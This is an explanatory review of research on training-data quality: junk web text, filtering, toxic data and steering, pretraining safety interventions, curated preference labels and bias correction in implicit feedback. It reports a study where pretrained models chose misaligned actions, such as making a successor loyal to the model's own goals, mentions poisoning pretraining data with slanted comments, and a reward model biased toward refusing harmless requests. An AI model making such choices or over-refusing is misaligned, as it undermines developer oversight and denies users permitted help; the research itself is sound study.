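Reasoning declined steadily as the share of junk rose, and most wrong answers came with no reasoning. The other measures changed less steadily. The risk score rose sharply between 20 and 50 percent junk, then stayed about the same. The psychopathy score, which comes from multiple-choice questions about what to do in everyday situations, was lower at 50 percent junk than at zero.

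The control matters most for the safety results. Even without junk, extra training raised the risk score from 61.4 to 68.0. When the researchers sorted posts by content, the control model scored 83.8 and the junk model 84.4, so nearly all of the 23-point increase came from training on tweets of any quality. Comparing the junk model only with the original would have wrongly attributed the whole increase to junk. About half of the increase in psychopathy also appeared in the control. The personality result may be specific to Llama, since none of the three other models scored above 13 for psychopathy after training on only junk selected by engagement. Reasoning scores fell in all four models, but in the three besides Llama they fell only 4 to 7 points relative to the control.

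A random sample of tweets caused more than three quarters of the damage to retrieval and safety that the popular, short ones did. Ordinary tweets therefore account for much of the harm. Even cleaned web text lowered the reasoning score to 66.6. When the researchers varied popularity and length separately, popularity lowered the reasoning score by 17 points and shortness by 10, while shortness raised the risk score by 29 points and popularity by 6. Selecting text by likes thus seems to harm this model's reasoning more than its safety.

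The effect also depends on how much each training step changes the model. With steps a tenth as large, the gap in retrieval scores between the junk and control models shrank from 19 points to 4. A 70-billion-parameter model lost about 5 points on difficult science questions, but Xing and colleagues compared it only with the original model, so some of that loss may come from any extra training, not the junk text specifically.

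Attempts to repair the junk-trained model only partly worked. When it criticized and revised its own answers, it made more mistakes. Critiques from GPT-4o-mini helped, but they also supplied outside knowledge. Fine-tuning on 50,000 instructions, which contained nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, narrowed the gap to the original model from 20 to 17 points in reasoning, from 23 to 9 in retrieval and from 27 to 17 in risk. Extra training on clean text helped less. These results suggest lasting damage, but the control model also fell 4 to 7 points short of the original scores, so matching them is a demanding target.

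### How much text is worth keeping?

Xing and colleagues further trained a finished model on a small, concentrated set of tweets. In pretraining, low-quality text is instead part of a vast mixture, and removing it leaves the model less to learn from. Developers can train on the remaining text several times, but the model learns less from each repetition.

Suppose a collection has 10 good documents and 90 ordinary ones. A good document is worth 4 points the first time the model trains on it, an ordinary one is worth 1, and each repetition is worth half as much as the time before. The table compares training on the good documents alone with training on a random selection from the whole collection without repeats.

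| Documents processed | Good documents only | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 13 |
| 50 | 77.5 | 65 |
| 100 | 79.9 | 130 |

The strict filter works best when computing power is scarce, but it can never yield more than 80 points. With enough computing power to process 100 documents, the best plan is to use each good document twice and 80 ordinary documents once, which yields 140 points.

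Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found this pattern in models that match images with captions. They started with 128 million image–caption pairs and used a popular filter to keep the best 10 percent. When training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats, accuracy was 7.5 points higher with the filtered set. Beyond about 450 million examples, when each filtered pair had appeared about 35 times, the unfiltered set was better. In their formula, as in the table, an example's usefulness halves after a fixed number of repetitions, but they apply the halving to the rate at which errors decline.

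Models trained with more computing power can benefit from less filtering even when they never train on the same text twice. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that, in this setting, the best share of text to keep rose from 3 percent with 10^20 arithmetic operations of training to 30 percent with 10^23. This may be because larger models learn more from varied, messy text. However, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), which scored documents differently, found no clear trend after accounting for random variation.

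*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared an unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it. A model with 15 million parameters never did as well on the unfiltered text as on most of the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best without any filter. Adding web documents with their words in random order, twice as many as there were intact ones, also improved the 330-million-parameter model once it had trained long enough. A model can still learn from a scrambled sentence that "France" and "Paris" occur together, and a large enough model can keep scrambled and normal text apart.

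Few builders have enough compute to benefit from dropping filters yet. Mohri and colleagues predict that, for the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text will beat one standard filter at about 10^30 operations, around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. Extending the trend from 3 to 30 percent instead puts the crossover at roughly 10^25 to 10^26 operations. The two studies used different collections and filters, and both predictions go far beyond the experiments, so the timing is very uncertain.

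Larger models are still vulnerable to text that is consistently wrong. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough documents calling Copenhagen the capital of France would learn exactly that. In a small check of four subjects, documents supporting the correct answer to a test question outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one, which may explain why raw web text did so little harm. Deliberately slanted text can affect a model in much smaller amounts. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that small models' preferences shifted when slanted public comments made up a tiny share of their training text, although fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models.

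### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

The filtering results concern ability, mainly the ability to predict text. A model that accurately predicts an abusive forum post scores well on this, but its builders don't want it to write such posts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied abusive output in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text (about 20 billion tokens) plus text from 4chan, a largely unrestricted forum. The 4chan text made up 0 to 25 percent of the total.

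Before the researchers took steps to reduce toxicity, the model became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in its training data rose to 20 percent. After those steps, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than the one trained on none. The table shows toxicity on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, and the loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
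|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Training on preference pairs | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Steering means changing a model's internal activity while it writes. A network represents a concept such as toxicity roughly as a direction in a space with many dimensions. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's *entanglement* by its largest overlap with any other:

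entanglement = the largest |v · w|,

where v is the concept's direction, w is the direction of another concept, and both have length 1. If toxicity and medical vocabulary overlap by 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from medical vocabulary. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large. In a toy network, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. This suggests that a model with almost no toxic training text has no clear direction for toxicity, which makes steering both weaker and more damaging.

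Strong steering makes the benefit look larger than it is, because it also did more damage to the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text. A fairer comparison is the 4chan model with weak steering against the clean model with strong steering. The 4chan model was still less toxic (16.3 compared with 19.8) and had a much lower loss (2.65 compared with 2.88). The advantage of steering shrank when 4chan text exceeded 10 percent, and ordinary fine-tuning on good answers gained little from the 4chan text. The benefit also depends on keeping the treatment in place, because the 4chan model is the more toxic of the two without it.

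### Learning to recover from a bad start

Filtering may also leave a model unprepared for unsafe text that a user supplies. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, argue that a model that never trains on such text doesn't learn to steer away from it. Their method, developed at Meta, keeps the unsafe opening of a document and changes what follows. A stronger model can either rewrite the next 128 tokens safely or compare possible continuations, including some written by the model in training, and choose among them. That choice serves as a measure of success, so the model in training does more than imitate text.

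In one experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter model started with an average safety score of 76.9. Further ordinary training on a more heavily filtered dataset left the score at 77.0, while the less filtered version lowered it slightly, to 75.5. Training the model to imitate safe rewrites raised the score to about 85. The best method, in which a judge chose among 16 of the model's own continuations, raised it to 91.1 without reducing performance on standard tests.

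Models trained from scratch scored even higher on safety, but those scores are harder to interpret because incoherent text is often harmless. One of the team's other models scored well by producing meaningless strings. Ordinary training gave a safety score of 85.2 and training on rewrites gave 96.7, but a separate judge preferred these models' writing to the original model's less than 2 percent of the time. Adding a judge during training gave a more convincing result, with a safety score of 97.5 and a preference rate of 32 percent on ordinary openings. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting entire toxic passages also reduced toxicity in the older GPT2-XL, but somewhat lowered the quality of the text.

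The timing of such changes also matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger and turned the worst ones into requests followed by refusals. In some versions, they also inserted a special marker into harmful text. They introduced this material at the start of training, after 20 percent of the tokens, or after 60 percent. They trained another model only on safe text.

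Under ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining, and starting the changes 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining worked best. Starting immediately worked better with a generation method that drops a draft when the harmful-text marker seems likely to come next, probably because the model had more time to learn what the marker means. Average ability differed by less than 2 points across all four schedules. The poor result for safe text alone is evidence against relying on filtering, but it doesn't prove that the lack of unsafe text caused it, because that model also went without the explanations and refusals that the others received during pretraining.

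### Examples of good behavior

Developers can also add text that shows the behavior they want. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on stories and articles about dangerous AI makes a model behave worse. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, then had them choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

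| Pretraining text | Main questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here, but adding good examples helped much more, even with the bad ones left in. The added stories made up about 1 percent of the text. The researchers had written thousands of them around each main question, so the held-out questions are a better test of whether the model learned something general. Adding the stories only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and average ability fell by at most 4 points.

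The difference persisted after a full round of fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made misaligned choices 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model with good examples. The model with added stories of misaligned AI also ended up better than the unfiltered one, which resembles Li and colleagues' result with 4chan. However, the test only asked models to choose between two written options, and a model may pick the right option without acting on it in a long task. Evidence from larger models is also lacking, because none of the language models pretrained from scratch in these experiments had more than 6.9 billion parameters.

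### Where deletion works

Filtering has a stronger record of keeping models from learning dangerous subjects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, describes researchers who filtered material on biological threats out of the pretraining text for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models were still resistant to learning the subject after 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens about it. Dangerous abilities of this kind require specialized knowledge, which filtering can withhold, whereas a model can learn rudeness and deception from ordinary text.

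The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also considers filtering effective against some unwanted abilities, but warns of high costs, errors and damage to the quality of the remaining data. Whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context, which an automatic filter can easily misjudge. Developers can combine filtering with later safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data before pretraining, then training a separate model for safety and merging what that model learned with another model's abilities.

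Later training can also undo some of what filtering achieved. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators produced some unsafe images even when a safety filter had flagged none of their training images. Fine-tuning the generators on only safe images then raised the rate of unsafe output, regardless of what share of the original training set was unsafe. Xing and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model, whose risk score rose even after training on high-quality tweets. A builder who checks safety only after pretraining would miss both increases.

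## Can a small curated set of preferences beat a large uncurated one?

Developers filter text mostly by deleting it, but they can also repair preference data. Each record labels one of two replies as better, so swapping the replies corrects a wrong label. Developers use these labels to measure success.

Curation usually combines several steps. People check labels against written rules. Several judges, human or AI, compare the same two replies, and curators keep the pair if the judges agree. Curators also remove duplicates and near-duplicates, which add little, and relabel pairs whose labels look wrong. These steps cost money that could otherwise buy more labels.

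### Skywork's 40 million comparisons

The main test of whether curation is worth the money comes from the AI company Skywork. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how the company collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99 percent contained prompts or replies written by language models, and AI judges had supplied many of the labels. The data was cheap and abundant, but it was not behavioral, so its errors came largely from the biases of AI judges rather than those of users.

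The first stage of cleaning ran for eight rounds. Language models described each pair, including the type of task, how controversial it was, and what a good reply would need. Human annotators then checked a small portion of the pairs. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have an AI tool run any code, but they made the final decision.

In each round, Skywork trained a reward model on AI-labeled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. To focus on the model's weak points, the team took the eight most similar pairs from the unchecked pool for every pair the model got wrong. It took fewer when the model was right but unsure, such as four if the model gave the correct reply a probability of 0.6. Several language models then voted on the new pairs after seeing similar ones with human labels.

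The second stage involved no people. Skywork trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked pairs and used it as a filter. In one of two checks, Skywork kept a pair if its label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. In the end, 26 million pairs remained. Skywork removed exact duplicates but apparently not near-duplicates.

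Fewer than 20 human annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. The total was roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each.

### Why flipping the discarded labels helped

Skywork measured the effect of each step using an early version of the collection, which had 16 million pairs. The table gives average benchmark scores for reward models trained on the pairs collected up to each round of the first stage.

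| Training pairs | Start | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone, discards flipped and added | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, discards flipped and added | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million unchecked pairs in the second stage left the model no better than one trained on the small starting set, while adding curated pairs brought the largest gains of the whole process. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 curated pairs outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. So a small curated set beat a much larger uncurated one here. But those 290,000 pairs were sampled from the finished curated dataset, and producing them required the human labels and the filters.

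The flipped pairs show that the filter could find wrong labels. If half of the discarded labels had been wrong, flipping them all would have left half of them wrong. When people checked a sample of the flipped pairs, they agreed with the new label 92 percent of the time, compared with only 57 to 61 percent when older reward models were the filter.

This doesn't prove that the errors were systematic, because a good filter can also pick out random ones. If 20 of every 100 labels are wrong at random and a judge is right 90 percent of the time, the judge rejects 18 of the wrong labels and 8 of the right ones. That means 69 percent of the rejected labels are wrong, so flipping them helps.

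The failure of the 12 million extra pairs is better evidence of systematic error. Even if 40 percent of their labels had been wrong at random, by the inverse-square rule they would have been as useful as about 480,000 clean pairs, six times the starting set of 80,000. Near-duplicates may explain part of the failure, but filtered pairs from the same pool helped a great deal. Systematic error could also explain why AI judges without human guidance improved the data only slightly, since they may have shared the mistakes of the AI judges that labeled it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues caution that they did not rigorously check the flipped pairs and that some discarded pairs may have been correct.

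Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two replies raised the starting model's score by just 0.4 points. Adding the AI-written descriptions increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure with search engines and other tools increased it to 3.2.

The cleaner data also produced better assistants, at least on general requests. A small Llama model averaged 40.9 on four tests after reinforcement learning with the new reward model, compared with 34.4 with an older and larger Skywork reward model. Skywork's new reward models worked less well for programming. In *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model trained with one of them averaged 29.3 percent on coding problems, while a model rewarded for passing actual tests averaged 37.0 percent. A model trained with the paper's own reward model, which was built from solutions to 24,000 carefully verified problems,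 averaged 38.6 percent.

### Many cheap labels, a few good ones, or both?

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between quantity and quality. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studies this choice using questions with two possible answers. Correct labels cost a hypothetical $1 each, and weak labels from a small language model cost $0.10. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned a larger model first on weak labels and then on correct ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget.

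The table shows averages over three sets of questions. The label counts are approximate because they are based on rounded percentages and on the assumption that the builder spends the whole budget.

| Budget | Best purchase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 170 weak labels | 60% |
| $65 | 650 weak labels | 70% |
| $257 | 1,200 weak and 135 correct labels | 77% |
| $1,025 | 420 weak and 980 correct labels | 82% |
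| $4,097 | 4,097 correct labels | 87% |

With little money, the builder should buy only weak labels, because the few dozen correct ones it could buy instead are too few for the model to learn the task. With $257, the builder should spend about half on each kind. The model learns most of what it can from the weak labels, and training on the correct ones then fixes some of its remaining mistakes. With a large budget, the builder should buy only correct labels.

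Random errors alone would not produce this pattern. By the inverse-square rule, labels with 30 percent random errors would be the better buy at any budget if they cost a tenth as much. The weak labels here probably lost their advantage because the small model made consistent mistakes, which limited what the larger model could learn from them.

The larger the model, the more label quality matters relative to quantity. Mallen and Belrose found that 256 correct labels on a test of general knowledge elicited most of the relevant knowledge in a 70-billion-parameter model, but did not do so reliably in an 8-billion-parameter one. They tested only two-way classification with known answers, where a developer can buy correct labels, whereas even expensive labels of user preferences are only proxies for what users want.

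Real price differences can be much larger than tenfold. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a cost of $0.67 for a human preference label and reports paying $0.0011 for one from GPT-4o, about 600 times less. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest how to divide a budget of $50,000, but the purchases they suggest would cost more than that. At their prices, $50,000 would buy 50,000 human labels ($25,000), 300,000 AI labels guided by human examples ($15,000), and automatic filtering of a million more pairs ($10,000).

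Later tests also favor using a few good labels to guide many cheap ones. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity, using 500 labeled pairs, and then used it to label more. This worked about as well as training on 1,000 to 2,500 of the dataset's original labels. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) similarly recommends choosing the best of many candidate replies for each comparison when human labels are scarce, and making more comparisons when labels are cheap.

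More data often makes little difference in practice. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) looked at 1,449 training methods that AI agents devised to fix problems such as hallucination and social bias. For most of the problems, the better methods did not use noticeably more data. But the methods differed in other ways too, so adding data to any one of them might still have helped.

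A small human-labeled set doesn't always beat a larger GPT-labeled one. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that a small reward model performed better when trained on 20,000 human-labeled samples from HelpSteer2 than on 240,000 GPT-labeled ones from UltraFeedback. But when Skywork trained reward models on versions of the same two collections, UltraFeedback scored higher, 68.8 to 63.6. The two comparisons used different base models and tests, so neither establishes a general rule.

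### Where the thousand-example claim came from

The idea that about a thousand good examples are enough comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). *LIMA* used text to imitate rather than preference labels, fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions and answers. Crowd workers judged the model's replies at least as good as GPT-4's 43 percent of the time, and generally preferred them to those of a similar model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use.

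LIMA's curated training set relied partly on behavioral data. Four hundred of its examples came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where the researchers took answers with a score of at least 10 and filtered them for length and style. Votes were a useful signal there because the community rewards helpful answers. They were a poor signal on Reddit, where the most popular answers were often jokes, so the researchers picked those examples by hand.

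In tests with a smaller model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding up to 16 times as many filtered answers brought no improvement. But the small set had only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and the main model responded safely to just 6 of 10 malicious prompts. The set also contained no conversations. Adding 30 raised the share of excellent replies in extended chats from 45 to 76 percent, which suggests that a few examples can fill a gap once the builders notice it.

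Later work found that the claim holds better for style than for ability. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024), a model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples solved 14.7 percent of a set of math problems, compared with 46.5 percent after fine-tuning on 1,000 math examples. Models learned the format of an answer from about 100 examples, but their accuracy kept rising with thousands more. GPT-4o nevertheless preferred the LIMA-trained model's math answers 84 percent of the time, so a builder who measured only approval would have chosen the less accurate model.

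A narrower version of the idea has held up. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measured how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model to a task and found that 151 kilobytes can be enough for strong performance on some tasks.

### What curators leave out

Cai and Li (2025) argue in *Users as Annotators* that users are better placed than annotators to judge answers to their own questions, which may concern subjects that no annotator knows well. ChatGPT sometimes has users pick the better of two replies, but they have little reason to choose carefully.

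Cai and Li propose a way to find the careful ones. The company takes one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and records how often each user picks the stronger model's reply. In their formula,

probability of picking the stronger model = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2),

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.7, an attentive user picks the stronger model 70 percent of the time, a user with η of 0.2 picks it 54 percent of the time, and a user who clicks at random picks it half the time. The company then trains only on labels from attentive users.

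This filter can also remove honest disagreement. In its simplest form, the method assumes μ is the same for everyone, so a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's short, plain answers looks careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users to relax this assumption, but someone still has to decide which differences between groups are legitimate.

Written guidelines raise the same problem. Skywork's annotators followed AI-written descriptions of what a good reply should contain, and started with objective, uncontroversial pairs. They discarded a pair if they couldn't decide which reply was better. About a quarter of the pairs were moderately or highly controversial. Leaving out the hardest of these makes labels more consistent but also removes evidence about questions users disagree on. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not fully capture minority preferences.

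Replacing trained annotators with a broader group of untrained ones may not help. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models should reflect the people who will use the final system, but also notes that existing models often judge better than non-expert raters, so only the best annotations can still improve those models.

### Users' signals against annotators' labels

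Skywork's tests of individual datasets include a fairly direct comparison between a reward model trained on 100,000 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and one trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset labeled by annotators. The LMArena model was better at predicting other votes from the same website (69.4 percent compared with 65.5). The HelpSteer3 model was much better at telling correct replies from subtly wrong ones on the RM-Bench test (70.4 compared with 58.4) and had the higher average over seven tests (68.2 compared with 61.7). However, LMArena asks its visitors to vote, so this is not a test of implicit feedback.

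*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used people's ordinary behavior instead. It took public chatbot conversations and had a language model judge from each user's next message how satisfied the user was with the previous reply. In a sample, about 82 percent of messages gave no clear sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. After filtering, 186,000 labeled replies remained. Reward models trained on the same amount of data did better when the data came from ten times as many users, which supports the argument that a small team of annotators misses some of what users want.

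Correcting a small fraction of these logs fixed a reward model's severe bias against refusals but introduced a smaller bias toward them. The researchers used a language model to find and fix 572 cases, 0.3 percent of the data, in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. This raised the reward model's accuracy on harmful requests, where a refusal is the better reply, from 28.5 to 90.4 percent. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer, fell from 97.0 to 72.0 percent.

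On five shared tests, the 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward scored 5 to 10 points lower than a Skywork reward model built on a Qwen3 model of the same size, but it had less than 1 percent as many training examples. It did better than many older reward models on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse reply has the more attractive style. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long answers that are wrong. These results are more encouraging than those Liu, Zhang and Choi got when they trained chatbots on complaints from the same source, though good test scores don't rule out overoptimization.

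User-written text can also help without serving directly as a label. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model generated questions that web texts, including posts from question-and-answer sites, could answer. It then generated several replies to each question, and a reward model scored them using the original text as a reference. Training on 60,000 texts gave a 7-billion-parameter model a 35.9 percent win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, after correcting for length, compared with 26.6 percent from training on the same number of UltraFeedback prompts without reference texts.

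The amount of text mattered more than its quality in this experiment. A clumsy post could still supply useful facts for judging a reply, because the model didn't imitate the text or treat its popularity as success. But an AI judge scored the replies in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show that users' posts are better than expert labels.

No published study appears to compare a company's logs with curated labels at equal cost. Classifying a million user messages with GPT-4o, at $0.0011 each, would cost about $1,100, which would buy only about 1,600 human comparisons at $0.67 each. A fair test would require training one model on each set and a third on a mixture with the same total cost, then asking users some weeks later whether the advice had helped. It would also need separate results for refusals and other rare cases.

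## Can biased behavioral data be corrected?

Users' reactions cost almost nothing to collect, so builders have good reason to try correcting the bias in them before paying annotators for better labels. Several statistical methods can do this, but each needs a fact missing from the log, such as how often satisfied users react. When builders have that fact, the correction turns systematic error into random error, so a large log becomes an advantage again.

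### What silence means

A user who copies a chatbot's reply probably liked it. A user who doesn't copy it may have disliked it, or may have liked it and had no use for a copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write this as

Y = Y* × T,

where Y* is 1 if the user liked the reply, T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on that opinion, and Y is 1 if the log shows a copy. The log contains Y but neither of the other two. The propensity, here the share of satisfied users who copy a reply, can differ greatly between kinds of conversation. Here is an invented example:

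| | Factual questions | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 60% | 80% |
| Satisfied users who copy the reply | 50% | 5% |
| Replies copied | 30% | 4% |
| Replies copied, divided by the propensity | 60% | 80% |

Factual answers score more than seven times as high as conversation if we measure quality by how often users copy a response, even though users like the conversation more. A chatbot trained on this copying data might learn to answer a casual remark with a list of facts.

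Dividing by the propensity restores the right order only if the builders know what it is. If they assumed that 10 percent of satisfied users copy replies in open conversation, they would estimate satisfaction there at 40 percent and again rank open conversation below factual answers. In this example, any guess above 6.7 percent gives the wrong order.

### Counting a click by its chance of happening

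Search engines face an easier version of this problem. People look at the top results far more often than at those further down, so a good result in tenth place gets few clicks. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) corrects this position bias with *inverse propensity weighting*, which counts each click as 1/propensity clicks, where the propensity is the probability that a user looks at the clicked result's position.

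Click data can be corrected by giving more weight to clicks on results that users see less often. If users look at the tenth result one time in ten, each click there counts as ten. A relevant result in that position gets a tenth of the clicks it would get if everyone saw it, so the weighting gives it full credit on average. This works for any position that users sometimes look at. The calculation uses only clicks, so nobody has to decide whether an unclicked result was bad or unseen.

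Joachims and colleagues measured the propensities with a small experiment. For some users, they swapped the top result with one from a random lower position. Because the result is the same in both places, if people click it 20 percent of the time in first place and 4 percent in eighth, they look at eighth place a fifth as often. These ratios are enough to compare rankings. Ant used a related approach when it let payments through to learn which ones were fraudulent.

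To test the method, the researchers took hand-judged search queries and generated artificial clicks with a known position bias. About a third of the clicks fell on irrelevant results. A ranking system trained on the raw clicks hardly improved with more clicks. The same type of system trained on weighted clicks kept improving and approached the quality of one trained on all the hand-made judgments. In another run, five times as many clicks helped the weighted system but made no difference to the unweighted one.

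The method also worked on a live search engine for scientific articles. The researchers swapped results for seven days and trained on about 7,200 clicks from another 21 days. They then showed users a mixture of results from two systems and counted which system's results attracted more clicks. The weighted system won 95 queries against the unweighted one, lost 60 and tied 102. It also beat the search engine's hand-tuned ranking, with 87 wins, 48 losses and 83 ties.

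Mistaken clicks do not distort the ranking if users click relevant results more often than irrelevant ones and the click rate is uniform within each group. Clickbait breaks the uniformity condition because a misleading headline attracts more mistaken clicks than a dull one. Knowing which positions users look at does not correct for this difference.

### When almost nobody reacts

Inverse propensity weighting is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off when reactions are rare. If one in a thousand satisfied users reacts, each reaction has to count as a thousand satisfied users. In a sample of 1,000 replies, the estimated satisfaction rate would then be 0 percent with no reactions and 200 percent with two.

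This error is random, so more data reduces it. With the propensities in the table, builders would need about 2,100 replies to factual questions and 38,000 replies in open conversation to estimate satisfaction with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If only one satisfied user in a thousand reacted, builders would need about 2 million replies. A large company has that many replies in its logs, though perhaps not for every rare kind of request.

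Builders can reduce the swings by raising any propensity below a minimum, such as 1 percent, to that minimum. This makes the estimates steadier but brings back some bias. In experiments by Joachims and colleagues, it helped when clicks were few. Overestimating small propensities did little harm in those experiments, but underestimating them could make the results worse by giving a few clicks enormous weights.

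Weighting cannot help when the propensity is zero. For example, if users never put a heart on a justified refusal, the data contain no justified refusals with hearts to weight more heavily.

Chatbots also have no simple equivalent of swapping search results. Swapping works because the same result can appear in two positions, but a reply from an open conversation wouldn't be the same reply in a factual one. A company could randomly vary how prominent the copy button is, but that would measure the button's effect, not how many satisfied users stay silent in each kind of conversation.

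### Estimating satisfaction and silence together

Wang and colleagues try to estimate preferences and propensities from the same log. Their method, ImplicitRM, sorts users' responses into four groups:

| Group | Liked the reply | Inclined to act | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | A copy |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Nothing |
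| Negative and passive | No | No | Nothing |

Two small networks read the output of a language model. One estimates the probability a that the user liked the reply, and the other estimates the probability t that the user was inclined to act. A copied reply certainly belongs to the first group. For a reply without a copy, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

a × (1 − t) / (1 − a × t).

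With a at 0.8 and t at 0.05, this is 79 percent, so the method labels the silent user as 79 percent satisfied and 21 percent dissatisfied. It trains the preference network on these split labels, trains the other network the same way, and then recalculates the groups with the improved estimates. It alternates between training and recalculating until training ends.

Wang and colleagues prove that the training loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss computed from users' true preferences. The proof assumes that the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones, but estimating those probabilities correctly is most of what the method is meant to do.

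The log may not be enough to determine both satisfaction and propensity, because it records only how often users copy replies, which is a × t. If they copy 4 percent, then 80 percent may be satisfied with a propensity of 5 percent, or 8 percent may be satisfied with a propensity of 50 percent. Both explanations fit equally well, and alternating between the steps doesn't reveal which is right. Starting from 80 percent, the next estimate of satisfaction is 4% + 96% × 79.2%, which is 80 percent again. An estimate that starts at 8 percent also stays there. The two networks could even swap roles, so that the one meant to learn preference learns propensity instead. Patterns across many conversations may favor one explanation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be the right one.

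In tests on three datasets, ImplicitRM still recovered preferences better than the alternatives. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each method's predictions explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best of 14 other methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

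Older methods could already achieve most of the improvement over treating silence as dislike. The researchers also used the reward models to train two chatbots for safety. On one safety test, WildGuardMix, the larger chatbot scored 77 percent when the reward model treated silence as dislike, 84 percent with the best alternative tested, and 88 percent with ImplicitRM.

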